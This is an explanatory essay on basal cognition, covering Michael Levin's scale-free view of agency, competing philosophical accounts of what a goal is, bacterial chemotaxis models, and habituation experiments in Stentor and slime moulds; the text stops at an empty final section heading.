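# Agency at Many Scales: Basal Cognition from Cells to Animal and AI Collectives

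## What the view claims and where it comes from

Basal cognition is the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in living things without nervous systems, and of how these capacities scaled up in evolution. A standard example is the planarian, a small freshwater flatworm. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* describes how a planarian cut in half becomes two healthy worms in about a week, as the head end grows a new tail and the tail end grows a new head. Growth stops once each half has replaced what it lacked.

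Some developmental biologists and philosophers see this as a simple form of agency, the capacity to act towards goals. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is the best known of them. He argues that the fragment's cells act together to restore a particular body shape, roughly as a thermostat restores a temperature, and that what brains do differs from this only in degree. His critics doubt that talk of goals adds anything to an ordinary explanation based on genes and chemical signals.

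### Four claims

Defenders of the view tend to present it as a package. It contains four claims, which need different evidence:

1. *Cognition comes in degrees.* It did not switch on at some point in evolution, and it does not switch on at some point in the growth of an embryo.
2. *Cognition does not need neurons.* Bacteria, plants and ordinary body cells have some of it.
3. *Cognition occurs at several nested scales at once.* A cell, the organ around it, the animal and the animal's colony can each pursue goals, sometimes against one another.
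4. *No scale is the only real one.* The whole animal has no special standing as the true agent, and neither do its molecules.

A person can accept that cognition comes in degrees and still hold that it requires neurons. Oest's *Life–Mind Continuity* gives the philosophers Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo as an example. They hold that life and mind are continuous, yet reserve cognition for creatures with nervous systems. Conversely, a biologist could draw a sharp line around life, count everything inside it as cognitive, and deny that cognition comes in degrees.

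The view also claims that agents exist at nested scales, which doesn't follow from learning in simple organisms. One can accept that a bacterium learns without granting goals to a liver or an ant colony. One can also grant small goals to cells and tissues but still treat the whole animal as the real agent, perhaps because natural selection acts mainly on whole animals. The claim that no scale is privileged therefore goes beyond the claim about nested agents, but it also depends on that claim, since it makes sense only if there are agents at more than one scale.

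Levin accepts all four claims, though his version of the last is milder than it sounds. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, treats every level of description as equally valid at the outset and uses experiments to find the best one for a given system, meaning the one that gives an investigator prediction and control for the least effort. One level may well prove best in a particular case, and he objects only to choosing it beforehand. He also separates the four claims from his laboratory work. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, grants that researchers can explore his hypotheses about electrical signalling and growth without accepting "minds everywhere". So when an experimenter changes the voltage of a tissue and the tissue builds something different, the result supports a claim about mechanism, but inferring agency from it takes further argument.

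The main argument that cognition comes in degrees is historical. Animals with brains descend from single cells, and each animal also grew from one. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin describes an inactive egg cell slowly remodelling itself into a person who can reason about imaginary universes. But a gradual process can still produce a sharp change, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Oest reports that philosophers dispute this point, with Erik Myin and Jasper van den Herik arguing that new kinds of cognitive capacity can arise from older ones without any inexplicable jump in the process. The evolutionary argument therefore establishes that brains had precursors. Whether those precursors count as cognition depends on what the word means, and psychologists have complained for well over a century that they have no agreed answer.

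### Sources of the view

The idea is older than the term "basal cognition". The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings studied single-celled creatures, notably *Paramecium*, in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) recounts that he thought their behaviour could teach us much about the behaviour of higher animals, including humans. Margaret Washburn's *The Animal Mind* (1908), the first American textbook of comparative psychology, began with the amoeba.

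Psychologists then dropped the subject. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, attribute this to behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, and to the limited imaging technology of the time. When cognition returned to favour after the Second World War, researchers modelled it on the computer, and biology remained marginal. Microbiologists worked out how bacteria steer towards food during the late 1960s and the 1970s. In 1980 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacteria as models for studying behaviour and even neurons, but cognitive scientists paid almost no attention to this work.

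Two other traditions supplied the theory. Levin took his notion of a goal from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that took shape in the 1940s. A feedback system compares its present state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. The set point is the system's goal, and having one requires no conscious purpose. The other tradition began with the Chilean neurobiologist Humberto Maturana, who wrote a research report called "Biology of cognition" in 1970 and then, with Francisco Varela, developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. In this theory, a living thing is a circular network of processes that keeps regenerating itself, which it can do only by interacting with its surroundings. Maturana and Varela counted that interaction as cognition and concluded that living is a cognitive process.

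Pamela Lyon, a philosopher of biology in Adelaide, based a research strategy on this inheritance. Her paper *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006) contrasts the "anthropogenic" approach, which takes human cognition as the paradigm and works down from it, with the "biogenic" approach, which starts from the facts of biology and works up to the human case. In June 2018 she and the philosopher Fred Keijzer presented the biogenic approach at a workshop at the KLI, an institute for theoretical biology near Vienna, whose participants included microbiologists, neurobiologists and philosophers. Lyon and Cheng trace the field's name, "basal cognition", to a slide shown at the end of the workshop, although the phrase already appears in the printed programme, KLI's *The Ground Floor of Cognition* (2018). They later found that William Miller had used it in 2016. *Reframing cognition* (2021) introduced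 the two-part journal issue that followed the workshop.

Lyon and Cheng insist that basal cognition is a method and not a kind of cognition. A researcher finds the simplest organism that shows some capacity, extracts principles from it, and tests them on more complex organisms. Levin's programme is more ambitious. His 2019 paper proposes a scale-free account, which applies in the same form to cells, tissues, organisms and groups. In 2020 he and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the case to general readers in the essay "Cognition All the Way Down". Levin's 2022 framework extends the account to machines and to hybrids of living and engineered parts.

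### Lyon's definition of cognition

Lyon defined cognition in 2020 as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to get to know its environment, assess the value of what it finds there and interact with it productively. These mechanisms serve the needs on which the organism's existence depends, the most basic being survival, growth and reproduction. Lyon and Cheng endorse this definition.

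The word "mechanisms" does not specify an organ, so a network of proteins qualifies if it performs the same functions. An organism needs memory, however brief, to get to know its environment. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves to better places by comparing the chemicals around it now with those of a moment earlier, which requires some trace of the earlier state. Valuing, which psychologists call valence, means that a stimulus attracts the organism, repels it or leaves it indifferent. The same stimulus can have any of these effects, depending on the organism's condition. The clause about needs rules out most of what the definition excludes, such as a thermostat, which senses and responds but does not depend on the room's temperature for its own survival.

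Lyon divides the function into a "toolkit" whose parts researchers can study more or less separately. For well-studied bacteria she lists sensing, valence, behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, the combining of signals from several sources, and communication. She gives such terms a broad biological sense beside the narrow human one:

| Capacity | Broad biological sense | Narrow human sense |
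|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information detached from the immediate stimulus |
| Learning | Change of behaviour through experience | Conditioning; changing the rules that govern behaviour |
| Motivation | Implicit goals that arise from the conditions of staying alive | Goals that are explicit to the agent |
| Awareness | Turning towards a stimulus; selective attention | Reflection on oneself; "what it is like" to be someone |

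A bacterium easily meets the definition in the middle column, and a critic can fairly complain that the choice of column determines the answer. Lyon and Cheng openly accept that, by their definition, all life engages in cognition. They also concede that there is no consensus. Some philosophers require much more, and *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites as an example Adams's demand for states that represent the world. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of a word, but whether a given cell can learn, and by what mechanism, is an empirical question, and evidence on it is relevant whichever definition one prefers.

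Levin uses the word "cognition" more widely than Lyon. In his 2022 paper, cognition is the computation between perception and action that lets a system draw on more than the present moment, and the system need not be alive. Lyon begins from an organism with needs, so her definition does not obviously cover a tissue or a flock. The wording that she and Keijzer adopted for the 2018 workshop comes closer, because it adds the organism's interactions with its own internal milieu. They make clear in their programme notes that they were thinking of how the body is built and maintained.

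### Membrane voltage and gap junctions

Cells must coordinate over distances much larger than themselves to build or repair a body. Levin's proposals about how they do this are based on two pieces of ordinary cell biology.

A thin membrane encloses every cell. Proteins in the membrane control the movement of ions, which are atoms or molecules that carry an electric charge, such as sodium and potassium. Some of these proteins are pumps, which use energy to push ions across, and others are channels, which let particular ions leak through. Together they maintain a difference in charge called the membrane voltage, which makes the inside of a typical animal cell tens of millivolts more negative than the outside. A cell depolarises when this voltage shrinks and hyperpolarises when it grows. Neurons signal by reversing the voltage for about a thousandth of a second. In other tissues the voltage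 changes much more slowly, and the changes can affect which genes a cell switches on.

Some ion channels open or close in response to the voltage they help set, which creates a feedback loop. Some loops hold the voltage steady. Others give the cell two stable voltages, so a brief push from one to the other has a lasting effect. Levin compares these channels to transistors and treats the lasting effect as an elementary memory, since the cell is in a new state with the same DNA and stock of proteins.

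A gap junction is a channel that lets ions and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of its neighbour. Coupled cells therefore tend to share their electrical state, and a disturbance at the edge of a tissue can affect cells deep within it. Cells can open and close their gap junctions, so the coupling can change from one hour to the next. The voltages across a tissue form a bioelectric pattern, which can influence what the tissue builds.

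Levin regards this coupling as a binding mechanism, or "cognitive glue", meaning a process that makes parts act for a goal of the whole. One reason to expect electricity to serve this purpose is its speed. Lyon and Cheng cite a calculation that a chemical signal would take about 40 seconds to diffuse from one end of a *Paramecium* to the other, far too slow to coordinate its movements. Bacteria in the dense colonies called biofilms coordinate electrically without gap junctions, through waves of ions that travel outside the cells. Levin allows that chemical or mechanical signals could also act as binding mechanisms.

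### Agency and consciousness

A tissue could do all this without feeling anything. Agency concerns what a system does, which an observer can test from outside, whereas consciousness concerns whether there is something it is like to be that system. Levin's 2019 paper is almost entirely about agency. Some of the philosophers Oest discusses also separate the two, granting every living thing a minimal mind but supposing that sentience arose later, with nervous systems.

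This also separates the view from panpsychism, the doctrine that consciousness, or some precursor of it, is a basic feature of all matter. A panpsychist attributes some experience to a clock's matter regardless of what the clock can do. Levin would rank the clock by experiment, testing what it takes to change its behavior. A mechanical clock ranks at the very bottom because someone has to rebuild it. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to training, and a human being may respond to an argument.

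The separation is not quite complete. At the end of the 2019 paper, Levin admits that his model does not explain why any function comes with experience. He then suggests that there may be something it is like to be an organ, and allows that the model "can perhaps be seen as a form of panpsychism". His reason is that neural and non-neural networks differ very little apart from their speed. The four claims do not depend on this suggestion, which is much less well supported than the work on growth and repair because nobody knows which features of a brain matter for experience.

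### Aggregates and collective agents

If agents can contain agents, then we need a way to tell whether a group of agents is itself an agent. Some groups are only aggregates, sets of interacting parts with no goal beyond those of the parts. For example, commuters fill a railway station at eight every morning, but each of them only wants to get to work. A collective agent is a group with at least one goal that none of its members has. Levin's best candidates are tissues. A salamander's limb regrows to the right length and stops, and he points out that the length of a limb is not defined at the level of a single cell. If the growth has a goal, it is hard to see how that goal could belong to any one cell.

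Ordinary speech does little to help tell the two apart. People say that the Supreme Court has an opinion or that a town has sent a letter, and Levin takes such phrases as a reason to test, with tools from information theory and reinforcement learning, whether human groups ever behave as single goal-seeking individuals. An orderly outcome will not settle the question, since the commuters produce one too. Settling it requires finding what makes a goal the group's own and a way to detect that from outside.

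## What it means for a system to have a goal

Whether a group has a goal that its members lack depends on what a goal is. There are four main accounts:

- *Cybernetic.* A goal is a state that a system approaches by sensing its distance from that state and acting to reduce the distance.
- *Organisational.* A goal is a condition that a system must meet to stay in existence, and that it acts to meet.
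- *Selected effects.* A goal is whatever natural selection favoured a trait for doing.
- *Interpretive.* A system has goals if treating it as though it had beliefs and goals predicts it better than rival methods do.

All four fit a person looking for her keys, but they differ on simpler cases, such as a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, a guided missile, a bacterium, and a bacterium that has no ancestors because a chemist has just built it from molecules.

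### Correcting errors

The cybernetic account goes back to an essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour in stages. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aimed at some final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it is controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the object's remaining distance from the final condition controls what it does next. A homing torpedo's behaviour is active, purposeful and teleological. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its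 orderly movement leads to no particular final state. A frog snapping at a fly has a purpose but hardly uses feedback, since the strike is over before any signal from the fly could correct it. Teleology in this sense does not require the future to act on the past, because the error at each moment causes the correction.

Levin presents the same idea as a test-operate-test-exit loop: the system checks for an error, acts, checks again and stops once the error is gone, as a thermostat does. A system can have a goal in this sense and still miss it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots, overcorrects and swings ever more widely. They compare it to patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

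Other philosophers have looked for marks of a goal in behaviour itself. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, takes two from a tradition that includes Gerd Sommerhoff, Ernest Nagel and Daniel McShea. They are persistence, the ability to hold a course towards the goal despite disturbances, and plasticity, the ability to change course when a disturbance makes the old one useless. Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah's movements vary with what catching the gazelle requires, so if the gazelle had turned left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way.

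A ball in a bowl nearly meets both criteria, which is a problem for them. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, by a different route each time, and returns if someone nudges it. We can't exclude it on mathematical grounds either, because for small displacements gravity pushes the ball back with a force proportional to its distance from the bottom, and an engineer could write the same equation for a simple controller.

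Rosenblueth and colleagues would exclude the ball because its behaviour is passive, since the energy came from whoever lifted it. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, although a soaring bird may well be heading somewhere. Nagel had a better reason for excluding the ball. He required the disturbance and the response to be independent, meaning that either could in principle vary without the other. A thermostat meets this requirement because a separate sensor connects the temperature to the heater. Someone could cut the wire, or put a candle under the sensor and keep the heater off while the room goes cold. The ball fails the requirement because its displacement directly fixes the force on it.

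### How *E. coli* returns to its baseline

*E. coli* is a biological example. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so its runs towards food last longer. If an experimenter suddenly raises the concentration of an attractant everywhere, the cell tumbles less at first but returns to its usual rate within minutes, even though the attractant is still there.

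Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, explained this with a model of the proteins involved. Receptors on the cell's surface belong to complexes that switch between an active and an inactive state. Active complexes send the signal that makes the cell tumble, and attractant makes them less likely to be active. A slower process then compensates. The enzyme CheR makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them.

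The model depends on a difference between the two enzymes. In its simplest version, CheR adds tags at a constant rate, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If *A* is the activity of the receptors and *m* the amount of methylation, then

dm/dt = r − b · A / (K + A)

Here *r* is the rate at which CheR adds tags, *b* is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and *K* is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. CheR must be the slower enzyme, so *r* is less than *b*. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at only one level of activity:

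A₀ = K · r / (b − r)

If *b* is three times *r*, the baseline *A₀* equals *K*/2. Suppose added attractant halves the activity to *K*/4. CheB then removes tags at only 0.6*r*, while CheR still adds them at *r*, so tags accumulate and activity rises until it returns to *K*/2, where the two rates are equal again. The equation for *m* does not include the attractant concentration, so the baseline is the same at every concentration.

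Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised a standard engineering design in this model. Close to the baseline, the equation simplifies to

dm/dt ≈ −k (A − A₀), and therefore m(t) ≈ m(0) − k ∫ (A − A₀) dt

where *k* is a positive constant. The methyl groups thus hold a running total, or integral, of the cell's past errors. A controller that responds only to the present error usually leaves some of it uncorrected, because its correction would vanish along with the error. An integral controller keeps adjusting for as long as any error remains, and it retains the adjustment afterwards. Yi and colleagues argue that a system needs integral control in some form if it is to return exactly to its baseline without finely tuned parts.

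Barkai and Leibler tested how much tuning their model needs by randomly changing all its biochemical parameters by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues then varied the concentrations of the proteins in living *E. coli*. A cell's adaptation time and baseline behaviour changed a great deal, but how precisely it returned to that baseline did not.

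The set point *A₀* is the activity at which two reaction rates balance, and it moves if the cell makes more CheR. No molecule stores its value, so a system can return reliably to a state without containing a separate record of it. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that truly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that a near-perfect return may serve a cell well enough. Each receptor also has only four or five sites for methyl groups, so a large enough stimulus can exceed the cell's ability to correct for it.

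### Regulation and equilibrium

After a lasting rise in attractant, *E. coli*'s receptors return to their old level of activity because methylation cancels the effect of the rise. A ball in a bowl also settles into a stable state, but if someone tilts the bowl and leaves it tilted, the ball comes to rest in a new place. Receptors that merely bound the attractant and settled would be like the ball, and would stay less active for as long as the attractant remained.

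However, returning to a baseline does not quite prove regulation. *Unraveling Adaptation in Eukaryotic Pathways* describes simple models that adapt using only energy from the stimulus. They lose most of this energy just after the stimulus changes, and the loss falls to zero as they settle. A bacterium keeps using energy even when nothing changes, and it adapts less precisely if it uses less. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* estimates that responding to a step in attractant uses only about 10 per cent as much energy as the cell uses over the same period to keep its sensing system running and ready to respond.

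### Staying in existence

A bacterium that kept its tumbling rate steady but never found food would starve. The steady baseline helps the cell find food by letting it detect the next change in concentration. The cybernetic account identifies a set point but gives no reason to call finding food the cell's real goal and the baseline only a means to it. The organisational account gives a reason, because the cell's existence depends on food.

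Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed one version of this account, which Fulda summarises. They begin with constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction, and a membrane holds chemicals together. In a living cell, the constraints depend on one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes concentrated, and the enzymes help make the membrane. This is organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another, so the system's own activity keeps it in existence. Unlike a planet following its orbit, such a system can fail, because it falls apart if it does not do what its upkeep requires.

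Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three requirements for an agent and illustrate each with a case that fails it:

- *Individuality.* The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a container fails because the container sets its limits.
- *Asymmetry.* The system must regulate its interaction with its surroundings. A kitten benefits from its mother's warmth, but the mother does the regulating.
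- *Norms.* The regulation must serve a standard that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they serve no such standard.

The second requirement needs care, because every system and its surroundings affect each other. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment, each changes in a way that depends on both:

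dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the system and its environment alike. Barandiaran and colleagues add a third, Δp = H(S), which holds only at certain times. It describes how the system's own state, *S*, changes *p*, one of the conditions that govern the interaction. A diver falls just like someone who slipped off the cliff, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling. The equation also applies to a soaring bird, which steers with small movements while the wind supplies most of the energy.

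In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down alone. The network also depends on certain outside conditions, and it adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. The chemist's new bacterium would meet this definition from its first moment. A thermostat would not, because it doesn't fall apart when the room gets cold, and neither would a missile, which destroys itself when it hits its target. Fulda calls the goals of such machines extrinsic because they come from a designer.

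It is less clear than it first seems whether *E. coli* has a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues' example of an agent is a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism. But Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond and recover in the same way, but the cell gains nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that a subsystem which enforces a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole organism, acts like an outside constraint on that organism. The circuit in the Barkai–Leibler model looks like such a subsystem. One could reply that steering usually brings the cell to food and that the cell builds and maintains the circuit itself. That seems fair, but it places the goal in the whole cell rather than in the feedback loop.

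Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to whole organisms. They allow that the processes in a network could be tissues, patterns of brain activity or even social habits. To be an agent, a tissue would still need a self-maintaining network of its own, because it would not be enough for each of its cells to maintain itself.

Fulda objects that closure explains how a physical system can be an agent but leaves nothing for the goal to explain, since the mechanism already accounts for everything that happens. He proposes identifying agents first by their persistent and plastic behaviour, then using closure to explain what makes that behaviour possible.

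### What selection favoured

The selected-effects account began as a theory of biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed an account of this kind in 1973, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed it in terms of natural selection. On this account, an *E. coli* cell that swims towards an attractant it can't use has made a mistake, because selection favoured its steering system for bringing the cell's ancestors to better places.

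The account's main attraction is that it can explain failure. A diseased heart is still for pumping even if it cannot pump, because its function depends on its history. The drawback is that two physically identical systems can have different goals. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. Nothing in the copy has a history of selection, so its heart has no function, and Millikan accepted this conclusion. Likewise, the chemist's bacterium would swim up a gradient exactly as its natural twin does, but on this account it would have no goal in doing so.

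Most people find that hard to accept, and I think their doubt is justified if the question is what the system is doing now. The account is much more persuasive as an answer to why the steering system exists, which Fulda treats as a separate question. The difference matters in practice for biobots, small moving bodies that researchers build from animal cells, because natural selection favoured the cells' abilities but never acted on those bodies.

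Machines also lack a history of natural selection, though some philosophers count a designer's choice as a kind of selection. On this view, a thermostat has the purpose of controlling temperature even if it is broken.

### What predicts best

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the system will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player facing a computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, since nobody can follow the computer's electrical activity during a game. Dennett held that if people can reliably predict a system's behavior this way,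 it has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters.

Treating the ball in the bowl as if it had beliefs and goals doesn't help us predict it, because physics already does that easily. Treating the missile this way helps a good deal, since a pilot who assumes that it is trying to hit the aircraft will correctly expect it to turn whenever the aircraft turns. A thermostat falls between the two. Dennett was willing to grant it very simple beliefs and goals, but the design stance predicts it about as well. The new bacterium and its twin behave in the same way, so we would attribute the same goals to both.

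An obvious objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. A being who could calculate the path of every molecule would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps nothing would have goals for that being. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. Many different arrangements of molecules lead to the same outcome, and someone who works molecule by molecule cannot see why. This reply works well for the cheetah, whose possible routes all end at the gazelle, but less well for a thermostat, whose pattern is so simple that little is lost by describing it in other terms.

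| Case | Cybernetic | Organisational | Selected effects | Interpretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Only if design counts as selection | Barely |
| Guided missile | Yes | No | Only if design counts as selection | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, if its steering serves its upkeep | Yes | Yes |
| Newly made bacterium | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes |

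### Problem spaces and competency

These examples mostly involve movement or temperature, but a system can also correct errors in other quantities. Levin and his colleagues describe all such cases as navigation towards a goal through a problem space, in which each point is a possible state of the system. The points are places for an animal looking for food, shapes for a regrowing limb, and patterns of gene activity for a cell changing which genes it uses.

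*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a target position in an embedding space. A system's competency is its ability to reach that target from many starting points by reducing its distance from the target. The paper connects this with William James's idea that intelligence means reaching a fixed end by variable means. A thermostat has very little competency because it can only switch a heater on or off, whereas a cold person can light a fire, put on a coat or go somewhere warmer.

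Hartl and colleagues' most striking example concerns planarians in water containing barium, which blocks the potassium channels in their cells. The worms' heads degenerate, then grow back able to tolerate barium. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so Hartl and colleagues ask how the cells find the right changes among tens of thousands of possible ones. They argue that trial and error would take too long and that the cells must use some shortcut. The shortcut could be a general stress response that happens to work against barium, which would be less impressive. Determining whether it is requires knowing how the cells arrive at the solution.

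Every changing system moves through some space of states, as a rolling ball moves through a space of positions, so describing a process as navigation is not by itself evidence of a goal. Evidence comes from a perturbation test, which disturbs the system or blocks its usual route to see whether it still reaches the supposed goal. In the best tests, the old response no longer works and only a different one will succeed.

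### Levin's choice

Levin adopts the cybernetic account and defends it as a useful way to interpret systems. He describes his approach as a kind of intentional stance, extended beyond brains, and judges it by his usual test of how well it helps people predict and control a system. He thinks failing to recognise cognition where it would have helped an experimenter is as bad a mistake as seeing it where it is absent. He does not claim that his definition of an agent is the only useful one.

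This definition suits his scale-free programme because feedback can occur in a cell, a tissue, a machine or a colony. It does not require a history of selection, so he can study biobots on the same terms as animals. It also suggests experiments. If a tissue has a set point, an investigator should be able to find it, change it, and watch the tissue work towards the new one.

Levin's definition draws no sharp line between organisms and thermostats. He accepts this, but critics reply that it makes goals trivial, and his group has proposed a measure of search efficiency partly in response. The definition also doesn't explain why success matters to the system itself, as the organisational account does. Levin recovers some of that explanation by tracing goals to a drive in living things to reduce "stress", which he defines as the gap between present conditions and the best conditions for life.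 A thermostat has no such drive, so his explanation of how goals originated covers fewer systems than his definition of a goal.

The two parts of his position can also conflict. A feedback loop is a physical arrangement that exists whether or not calling its set point a goal improves anyone's predictions. And an observer may predict a system well by assuming it has a goal, even if no part of it senses an error. Barandiaran and colleagues warn that judgements of agency based on behaviour alone are less secure than those based on a system's inner organisation. After a successful perturbation test on a tissue, an investigator therefore still needs to find what senses the error, and whether the loop that corrects it belongs to the tissue, its separate cells or the whole animal.

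## Learning and choice in single cells

Part of this problem is easier with a free-living cell, because any loop that corrects its errors belongs to the cell itself. *E. coli* stores a brief memory in its methyl groups, but once it has adapted, it responds to the next rise in attractant much as it did to the last one. Psychologists call a change learning only if past experience alters how the organism later responds to the same stimulus.

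### Terms and controls

Behavioural scientists distinguish several kinds of flexible behaviour, and each has rival explanations that a careful experiment must exclude:

| Term | Meaning | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated, harmless stimulus declines | Fatigue, or senses that no longer register the stimulus |
| Sensitisation | A strong or repeated stimulus makes later responses stronger | Injury, or a stimulus that builds up, such as a chemical left in the water |
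| Associative learning | The organism learns that one event predicts another, or that its own action has a certain result | A general rise in responsiveness that either event alone could cause |
| Decision | The organism responds differently to the same stimulation, depending on its internal state | Differences in the stimulation that the experimenter did not notice |

In habituation, the response should return after a rest. Because a tired organism also recovers with rest, the experimenter rules out fatigue by also presenting a new or stronger stimulus. A habituated organism should still respond to it fully, which a tired one could not do.

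*Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* uses standard examples to illustrate the two main forms of associative learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a neutral stimulus that has been paired with one that matters to it, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell that had sounded with their food. In operant conditioning, the animal learns to link its own behaviour, such as pressing a lever, to a reward or punishment. Sensitisation can look like Pavlovian conditioning, because an animal that has received several shocks may jump at any sound. To tell the two apart, experimenters give a control group the same number of sounds and shocks, but at unrelated times.

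### Habituation in *Stentor*

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to a surface to feed and contracts into a ball when something disturbs it. It can't feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless bumps. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes how it stops contracting after repeated jolts. A stronger jolt still makes it contract at full speed, which rules out fatigue as the cause.

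A 2026 preprint, *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, measured habituation on a large scale. A machine tapped dishes of cells 60 times at intervals of one to three minutes, left them alone for one to five hours, and then tapped them 60 more times. Testing 100 cells at each of 12 combinations of timing produced 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted. The cells largely recovered during the rest but habituated faster the second time.

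This suggests that a cell keeps more than one record of the taps. Suppose that it kept only one, a quantity *x* that each tap raises and that drains away between taps. If *u* is the tapping and *y* the probability that the cell contracts, then

dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = g(x, u)

Once *x* has drained to zero, the cell must respond to the second series exactly as it did to the first. If *x* has only partly drained, the cell starts further along the same curve. Faster relearning after a full recovery therefore requires a second, longer-lasting quantity. The preprint found that recovery and faster relearning varied separately, which fits a chain in which one draining quantity feeds another.

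Researchers have also begun to identify the molecules involved. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, used two drugs to stop the cells making proteins. Such drugs tend to impair memory in animals, but they made *Stentor* habituate faster. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that the cell stores its memory by tagging proteins it already has, and that blocking the production of new ones may free resources for this. UCSF compares the machinery with that of human neurons. Some of the parts are similar, but the drugs' effect suggests that *Stentor* uses them differently.

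### Habituation in a slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can spread over several square metres. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, made 410 slime moulds cross a short bridge of gel each day to reach food. For five days, 200 crossed plain gel, 140 crossed gel containing quinine and 70 crossed gel containing caffeine. Slime moulds avoid both chemicals, but the doses were too low to harm them.

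On the first day, the slime moulds on plain gel took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross. Those facing quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross, and they crossed in a thin strand instead of spreading out. Over the five days, the quinine group's crossing time fell by half. Slime moulds facing caffeine hesitated for almost five hours at first, but this delay also shrank.

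On the sixth day, Boisseau and colleagues gave some of the trained slime moulds their usual repellent and others an unfamiliar one. Those given the usual repellent spread almost as widely as the controls on plain gel but were still a little slower. Those given the unfamiliar repellent avoided it as strongly as untrained slime moulds did. All of them then crossed plain bridges for two days. On the ninth day, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had at the start, while the caffeine group had regained only part of its aversion to caffeine.

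The switch of repellents rules out fatigue and a general dulling of the senses, but not a change in the sensors for one particular chemical, which is where Boisseau and colleagues suspect the habituation happens. Such a change would be close to sensory adaptation, which their definition of habituation excludes, although adaptation that lasted from one day to the next would be unusually slow.

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, found that slime moulds absorbed sodium while being habituated to salt. They kept the sodium through a month of dormancy and were still habituated when they revived. Slime moulds that were made to absorb sodium for two hours, without the usual training, also behaved as if habituated. The memory may therefore consist partly of the repellent itself, circulating inside the cell.

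This could explain another result from Audrey Dussutour's group, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember*. The researchers cut slime moulds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of them on salt, and let trained and untrained pieces fuse. One trained piece was enough to make the fused slime mould habituated. If absorbed salt carries the memory, the trained piece could have passed it on by sharing its fluid. But stored chemicals are probably not the whole explanation. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* repeated the quinine training and found that the slime moulds' internal tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh. Disrupting this network after training altered the habituated behaviour, which should not happen if only the stored chemical mattered.

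### Choosing among responses

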